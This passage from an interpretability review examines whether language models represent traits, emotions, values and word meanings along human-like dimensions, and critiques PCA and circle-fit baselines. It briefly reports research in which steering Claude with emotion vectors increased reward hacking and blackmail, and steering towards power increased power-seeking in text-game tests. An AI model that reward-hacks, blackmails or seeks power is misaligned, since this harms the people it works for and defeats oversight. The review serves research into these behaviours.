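Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, looked for the circle in the wording of a questionnaire whose 57 items measure 19 narrower values, such as personal security and the security of society. They used a text-embedding model to turn each item into a vector. Across the 171 pairs of values, the similarities between the vectors correlated at 0.74 with the correlations in survey answers from 49 countries. A two-dimensional map of the values was roughly circular, and after rotation its axes had congruences of 0.88 and 0.82 with those of the human map.

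Vectors for opposed values had clearly negative similarities only after the researchers subtracted the average of all 57 vectors. Before that, features shared by all the items, such as the opening "It is important to him", made even conflicting items look alike.

### Value directions and the circle

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) compared the theoretical similarities T with directions for 20 values in several models. For each value, they used questions with two answers, one expressing the value and one neutral. They subtracted the average of the 20 directions before calculating the cosines between them. The table shows how well the order of these cosines matched the order of T in Qwen3.5-9B, measured by Spearman's rank correlation.

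| Method of finding the directions | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Difference in sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Three methods that optimise a vector to change the model's answers | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The optimised vectors steered the target value about as well as the others but showed no reliable sign of the circle. A vector can therefore change a behaviour without having the expected relations to other vectors. Difference-of-means vectors fitted the circle better in larger models of the same family, and better before instruction tuning than after. In Gemma, by contrast, tuning had made no clear difference to the valence axis.

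The published p-value for the correlation of 0.51 is about 10⁻¹³, but it assumes that all 190 pairs of values are independent, which a Mantel test would not. The arguments used to write the questions often express several values, and two values that share arguments will have similar directions for that reason alone, much as trait scales can look alike because they share characters. When the researchers prioritised arguments that express a single value, the correlations fell but remained significant for the methods that compare activations.

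Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) extracted two vectors for each of Schwartz's ten values in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*). One came from answers in which the model expressed the value unprompted, and the other from answers to prompts that asked for it. They calculated the main direction shared by each pair of vectors. Two principal components explained 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared directions. On a map of these two components, the four regions of Schwartz's circle fitted their theoretical positions with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. The ten individual values also fitted significantly better than random baselines.

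### How much two components explain by default

Two principal components explain a large share of the variance among ten vectors even if the vectors are unrelated. Ten vectors of equal length at right angles have nine equal components after centring, so any two components explain 2/9 of the variance, or 22%. For n such vectors the share is 2/(n − 1), which is 40% for six emotions but only 1.2% for 171. Xing and colleagues found 55% to 75% for their six emotion vectors, which is therefore weaker evidence of structure than it seems.

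The 72.5% for values is far above the 22% expected from vectors at right angles, but that baseline is too easy to beat. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so even the difference between two random groups of answers tends to point along those directions. If two directions accounted for half of the variance in activations, two components would explain at least about half of the variance among ten such random differences.

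A better baseline would keep the same answers and group sizes but shuffle which answers count as expressing each value. The researchers would then extract ten new vectors, run the same PCA and repeat the whole procedure many times. If two components usually explained about 70% of the variance with shuffled answers, the 72.5% would not be evidence about how values are organised.

The fit to the circle needs its own baseline, because a few points are easy to fit. Take n points scattered at random in a plane (from the same normal distribution in every direction), then shift, rotate, reflect and scale them to match n equally spaced points on a circle. The average R² is

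3 / (2(n − 1))

The R² expected by chance is 0.17 for ten points but 0.5 for four. If each region of Schwartz's circle counts as one point, an R² of 0.65 or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The result for the ten separate values is therefore more persuasive than the R² for the four regions.

### When opposed values look alike

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found only part of Schwartz's circle of values in Llama-2-7b-chat. The researchers trained a linear classifier for each of the ten values to separate texts that express the value from matching texts that express its opposite. Values from the same region of the circle tended to have similar directions, but so did some opposed values, including security and self-direction. The researchers conclude that the model does not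 reproduce the human value system.

A shared component could produce this result even if the model did arrange values in a circle. Let two opposed values have directions e and −e, both of length 1, and suppose that the extraction method adds a piece of length s at right angles to both. Their cosine becomes

(s² − 1) / (s² + 1)

This is −1 without the shared piece, 0 when s = 1 and 0.6 when s = 2. The shared piece could reflect something common to all the positive texts, such as acting on principle. Abootorabi and colleagues removed any shared piece by subtracting the average direction, but Jin and colleagues don't describe doing this.

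But centring itself makes some similarities negative, so the sign of the cosine between opposed values is weak evidence for or against the circle. One could subtract the average from Jin's ten vectors and check whether security and self-direction are still more alike than most pairs. If they are, the disagreement is real, and could come from the model, which is older and instruction-tuned, or from the use of classifiers instead of differences of means.

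### Traits, emotions and values compared

The three areas of research differ in how much they have established.

| | Traits | Emotions | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of two largest components | 59% of 385 scales | About 40% of 171 emotions | 72.5% of 10 values |
| Match with people | 0.765 across pairs of scales, or 0.635 with prompts that name no characters | 0.71 to 0.83 for valence, lower and less stable for arousal | Up to 0.51 with the ideal circle, and 0.74 for survey items |
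| Replication | Human match tested in one model | Valence axis in many models | Partial circle in several models, with some contrary results |
| Causal tests | Cosines predict side effects poorly | Steering valence changes the tone of text | Steering one value tends to favour compatible values |

Traits appear to be concentrated in fewer dimensions than emotions. The participation ratio was 5.2 for the 385 trait scales and between 6.9 and 8.4 for the 171 emotions in the Gemma 2 models. This comparison is rough because the models differ, as do the lists' lengths and the number of near-synonyms they contain. The ten values are even harder to compare because their ratio cannot exceed nine after centring. A fairer test would extract equal numbers of traits, emotions and values from the same layer of one model, and repeat this with different random selections.

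**Match with people.** The correlations in the table measure different things. Those for traits are based on all the relations between scales, while those for valence are based only on where emotions fall on a single axis from pleasant to unpleasant, often for only 45 emotions. A model could place every emotion correctly on that axis and still confuse anger with fear. For values, 0.51 is the correlation with an ideal circle that real people fit only approximately, and 0.74 is the correlation with survey data.

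The valence axis has the strongest support, since it appears in Claude, Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Apertus, in base and instruction-tuned models, and with both stories and Reddit comments. The main trait axes also recur across models, but only one study has compared a full trait map with human ratings. The evidence that values form a circle is weaker because the fit depends heavily on the method, the model and whether the researchers subtract the average direction.

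Emotion vectors affect a model's behaviour as well as the tone of its text. Van der Ben and colleagues note that steering Claude with its emotion vectors made reward hacking and blackmail more common. Value vectors also affect behaviour outside questionnaires. In a test based on text adventure games, Han and colleagues found that steering towards power increased power-seeking, while steering towards benevolence reduced it.

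The most direct test of whether a map predicts side effects comes from the values research. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each of the 20 values and measured how often the model chose answers expressing each of the other 19. They then subtracted the average effect of each steering vector and the average change in each target value. Steering with the methods that compare activations tended to favour nearby values and work against opposed ones. The optimised vectors, which did not fit the circle, showed almost none of this pattern.

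This result is more encouraging than the steering study of 67 behaviours, in which cosines explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. But the tests are not equivalent, because the values experiment tested for an average tendency across the circle, while the behaviour study tested predictions of each side effect. The values experiment also used multiple-choice questions, where answers expressing compatible values may share wording. Measuring the same side effects in open-ended answers would show whether steering changes the values the model expresses or only makes certain phrases more likely.

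## Word meaning and what one domain says about another

Traits, emotions and values all concern people, but psychologists have found a similar structure in ratings of words for almost anything, including "winter", "sword" and "chair". If language models organise words in general this way, their trait maps may have little to do with personality in particular.

### Evaluation, potency and activity

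In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as warm–cold, soft–hard and ugly–beautiful, a method called the semantic differential. People tend to describe soft things as kind and strong things as big, even though these seem to be separate qualities. Three dimensions captured most of the variation in the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). The same three dimensions appeared in many countries. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) links evaluation to valence, activity to arousal, and potency to dominance, the feeling of being in control.

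Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for these dimensions in three sizes of Gemma 3, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They used only each token's starting numbers in the embedding table. For each scale, they chose ten pairs of opposites, such as good–bad and great–awful, and averaged the differences:

d = (1/10) Σ_j (a_j⁺ − a_j⁻) / ‖a_j⁺ − a_j⁻‖

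Here a_j⁺ and a_j⁻ are the vectors for the two words in pair j. A word's position on the scale is the cosine between its vector and d.

The human ratings came from a recent survey of 1,750 Americans, in which about 24 people rated each word on each scale. The researchers kept 301 words that are single tokens in the models. They dropped scales that were nearly duplicates, were too variable or had too few opposites, which left 28 scales. The words' positions in the models correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

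The relations between scales matched the survey even better. In the 12B model, the cosines between the 28 directions correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between the same scales in the survey. Geng and colleagues found almost the same figure, 0.765, for traits. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because 28 scales give only 378 pairs and people in the survey rated words instead of characters. But the embedding study used no characters, role-play or judge model, so a match this close may not require a model to represent how traits combine in people. Repeating the embedding study with the 385 trait scales would provide the word-meaning baseline that the trait study lacked.

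Three principal components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance in the words' positions in Gemma. If the 28 scales were uncorrelated, three components would account for 11%. This baseline is too easy to beat, as it was for the ten values. Directions between random pairs of words would give a fairer one.

| Component | Survey | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Evaluation: "fraud", "thief" – "graceful", "peace" | Evaluation, with bad–good as the strongest scale |
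| Second | Potency: "lazy", "soft" – "sword", "army" | Vibrancy: "plain", "slow" – "spicy", "fiery" |
| Third | Activity: "chair", "box" – "tornado", "puppies" | Roughly activity: "calm", "slow" – "rapid", "danger" |

Evaluation therefore appears clearly in both, while potency has no clear counterpart in Gemma.

### Side effects on the meaning of a word

Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether moving a word along one scale changes how the model rates it on another. For example, they asked the model whether it associates "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel", and recorded the probability of each answer. They then moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35% of its length, restored its original length and asked again.

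The larger the cosine between two scales, the larger the off-target effect. In the 1B model, the effect averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales. It was smaller in the 12B and 27B models but still increased with the cosine. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models showed a similar but somewhat weaker relationship.

A follow-up, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026), found much the same in the middle layers, where researchers usually steer models. It compared 32 scales in Llama and Qwen3 models, using activations for 360 words from plain prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the word. Only the evaluation component matched its human counterpart directly, but the first three components matched closely as a set once the researchers recombined them to fit. Two unrelated sets of three components would have an average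 squared correlation of only about 0.1 after such fitting, so the fitting alone is unlikely to explain the match.

Side effects again followed the cosine, but they were much smaller in the 70B Llama model than in the 3B one. Steering the 70B model also had about a tenth of the effect on the intended scale. The larger model seems harder to steer in general, so its smaller side effects do not show that its scales are more independent.

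These results are more orderly than those of Ong and colleagues, who found that cosines only weakly predicted side effects. The task may explain much of the difference. Choosing between "kind" and "cruel" takes one word and depends directly on what the model associates with "winter". Writing a whole answer takes many more steps, and the effect of steering can change at each one.

### Neutral domains have other shapes

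Osgood's method covers words on many subjects, but scales such as kind–cruel, foolish–wise and beautiful–ugly are all evaluative. Traits, emotions and values are also things people approve or disapprove of, so the similarity of their maps is weak evidence about more neutral concepts, such as months or kinds of fish.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that need more than one direction to represent them. In both models, the days of the week and the months each lay around a circle in calendar order. A circle needs two components of equal size, and neither runs from good to bad.

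Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate. Llama solved 143 of 144 problems such as "Four months from January is". The researchers then replaced a day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 10 of the 144 month problems, so a model can have these circles without being able to use them to calculate.

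The circle for weekdays is also less continuous than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps. When they steered in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Adding a time, as in "It was 9 a.m. on Monday", moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. The gaps between days therefore do not seem to represent times of day. Similarly, a point between "warm" and "diligent" on a trait map need not correspond to any trait.

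Categories have yet another shape, because they form a hierarchy. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied 957 concepts in Gemma, such as "mammal" and "animal". Their theory predicts that

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

In a language model's word vectors, the direction that separates mammals from other animals is at right angles to the direction for animals in general. The researchers measured the angles after whitening the vectors, which means rescaling the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. The measurements largely agreed with the theory.

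But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found the same right angles with categories of random objects, and even with untrained weights. It also found that joy and sadness came out at right angles after whitening, although they are opposites. To see how this can happen, suppose that whitening leaves three tokens with vectors a, b and c, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Put them in an invented category with the vector m = (a + b + c)/3. Then

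m·(a − m) = 1/3 − 3/9 = 0

The category passes the test even though it is meaningless. Whitening also reduced the match between Gemma 3's embeddings and human ratings by about 20%, so it removes some of the relations that a trait map is supposed to measure.

There is better evidence that models represent hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, predicted that the main components would separate broad branches before narrow ones, such as plants from animals and then birds from fish. Simple word embeddings and the output vectors of Gemma 2B both fitted this prediction much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words. The Gemma result held with and without whitening. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to middle layers and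 to multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth".

### Do the maps come from correlations in text?

Circles, hierarchies and trait maps could all come from the same source, which is how often words appear near each other. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j appear close together. The quantity

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

is zero if the two words appear together as often as chance predicts. If they do so twice as often, it is (2 − 1)/1.5 = 0.67. Simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate M, so words with similar companions get similar vectors.

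Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed how this produces a circle of months. In text, M_ij for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so it is roughly f(k) for months k steps apart. Multiplying this matrix by the list of values cos(30° × j), with j running over the 12 months, gives

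Σ_k f(k) cos(30° × (i + k)) = λ cos(30° × i), where λ = Σ_k f(k) cos(30° × k)

The sine terms cancel because f is the same forwards and backwards in the year. The cosine list is therefore an eigenvector of M, and the sine list is another with the same λ. Together they place the months around a circle. The same reasoning predicts a curve for historical years and something like a map for American states. These predictions matched both the activations of language models and word embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

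The months still formed a circle after the researchers removed all information about how often months appear near each other. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, and their links with individual months were enough to restore the months' order. Hierarchies come from the same kind of statistics, since words closer in the hierarchy appear together more often.

This is the best evidence that models get their maps from text, because the theory predicts the shapes from word counts. Neither study tested traits, but the theory extends naturally to them. If people use "kind" and "generous" near many of the same words, the two words should have similar vectors, and a model trained on text with different associations should have a different trait map. Deleting every sentence that contains both "kind" and "generous" would probably change little, for the same reason that the months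 stayed in a circle. To change the map, researchers would have to alter descriptions throughout the text, for instance by making generous characters disorganised more often.

### Does one evaluative dimension run through many domains?

Another explanation is that a model has a general representation of good and bad, and that traits, emotions and values look alike because they all draw on it. The first explanation could also be true, since the model could learn what is good or bad from text. But this one makes a stronger claim about the maps, that most of their similarity comes from the distinction between good and bad.

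The word studies support this explanation, because evaluation was the first component in the survey and in every size of Gemma 3. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) used about 450 sentences in nine emotion categories to find a valence direction in language models, without labelling any emotion as positive or negative. It also found a valence direction in models trained on images, sounds and recordings of brain activity. It fitted the direction separately for each kind of data, so the result shows that valence is prominent in all of them, but not that different domains share a direction inside one model.

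Evaluative meaning is also hard to remove from a model. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) removed one valence direction from the activations of Qwen3-4B and retrained a classifier to separate positive from negative film reviews. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier's score fell only from 0.909 to 0.907. Other directions still contained almost all the information it needed.

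This matters for the trait map, which still matched human ratings after PC1 was removed. Some of the remaining match could come from evaluation along other directions, so it is not clear evidence that the map contains much more than approval. If evaluation explains the similarity between domains, a good–bad direction learned from words for food or weather should also be a main axis for traits, emotions and values, and removing all evaluative information should make most of the similarity disappear.

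### Do the researchers' methods impose the structure?

The third explanation is that prompts, judge models and post-training create much of the structure. The best evidence comes from studies where the data already contained the structure. For the adapters trained on 100 adjectives, an embedding model recovered the Big Five from the training text almost as well as the adapters did. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the valence direction they recovered from a model depended on which model had written the stories. The invented categories show that even the choice of how to measure angles can produce an orderly result.

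Methods probably don't explain all of the structure, though. The study of Gemma 3's embedding table used no extraction prompts or judge, and the circle of months appears in word embeddings that had no post-training. The factors also disappeared in adapters trained on shuffled data, so the analysis alone did not create them. But the Gemma 3 models were instruction-tuned, and the researchers chose the opposites that define each scale, so either could still have influenced that study's results. If methods do impose the structure, the trait map should change substantially with new prompts, a different judge or a base model.

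In several domains, a model's map reflects how people use words, and the evidence so far suggests that this is probably true of traits too. The particular shape of the trait map, with a few broad axes that each have a desirable end, also appears for emotions and values, but not for months or animals.

### A test that could separate the explanations

To compare domains fairly, researchers could use 20 traits, 20 emotions and 20 values, with 20 tools, 20 shapes and 20 trees as neutral domains. People would first rate all 120 concepts from good to bad, to check that the neutral ones are neutral. Using the same number of concepts in each domain would keep the components' shares of variance comparable between domains.

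The method would also have to be the same for every domain. The contrastive method would not work because some concepts, such as a hammer, have no opposite. Instead, the researchers could collect existing passages by human writers about each concept, average the model's activations on them, and subtract the average for the concept's domain. This would avoid role-play prompts and judges. Comparing the base and post-trained versions of one model in this way would show what post-training changes.

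The next step is to remove evaluation. Let g be a good–bad direction of length 1, estimated from words outside all six domains, such as words for food and weather. Estimating it from the traits themselves could remove structure that is specific to traits. If two concepts have a cosine of c with each other, and cosines of p and q with g, their cosine after the removal of g is

c′ = (c − pq) / √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

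Suppose two concepts each have a cosine of 0.7 with g. If their cosine with each other is 0.5, removing g from both lowers it to 0.02, so evaluation explained almost all of their similarity. If it is 0.8, removing g lowers it only to 0.61, so they have something else in common.

Removing one direction will not be enough, as the experiment with film reviews showed. The researchers would need to find and remove more directions until a classifier could no longer tell good words from bad ones. Each removal also deletes other information, so a control should remove an equal number of directions that carry as much variance but are unrelated to evaluation. The researchers would also have to remove evaluation from the word statistics before comparing them with the model, or one side of the comparison would still include it.

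| Change | If maps come from text | If evaluation dominates | If methods impose the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove evaluation | Each domain still matches its word statistics | Traits, emotions and values lose most of their structure, and neutral domains keep theirs | No specific prediction |
| Use new passages or the base model | Little change | Little change | Large change |
| Train on text with different trait associations, but keep each trait equally good or bad | Trait map follows the new associations | Little change | Little change if the method stays the same |

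The experiment in the last row would take the most compute because it requires training a new model. But it might not need a full training run, because usable trait vectors appeared very early in OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. Training two copies of a small model, one on the original text and one on the edited text, and comparing them early in training might be enough to tell whether their trait maps were diverging.
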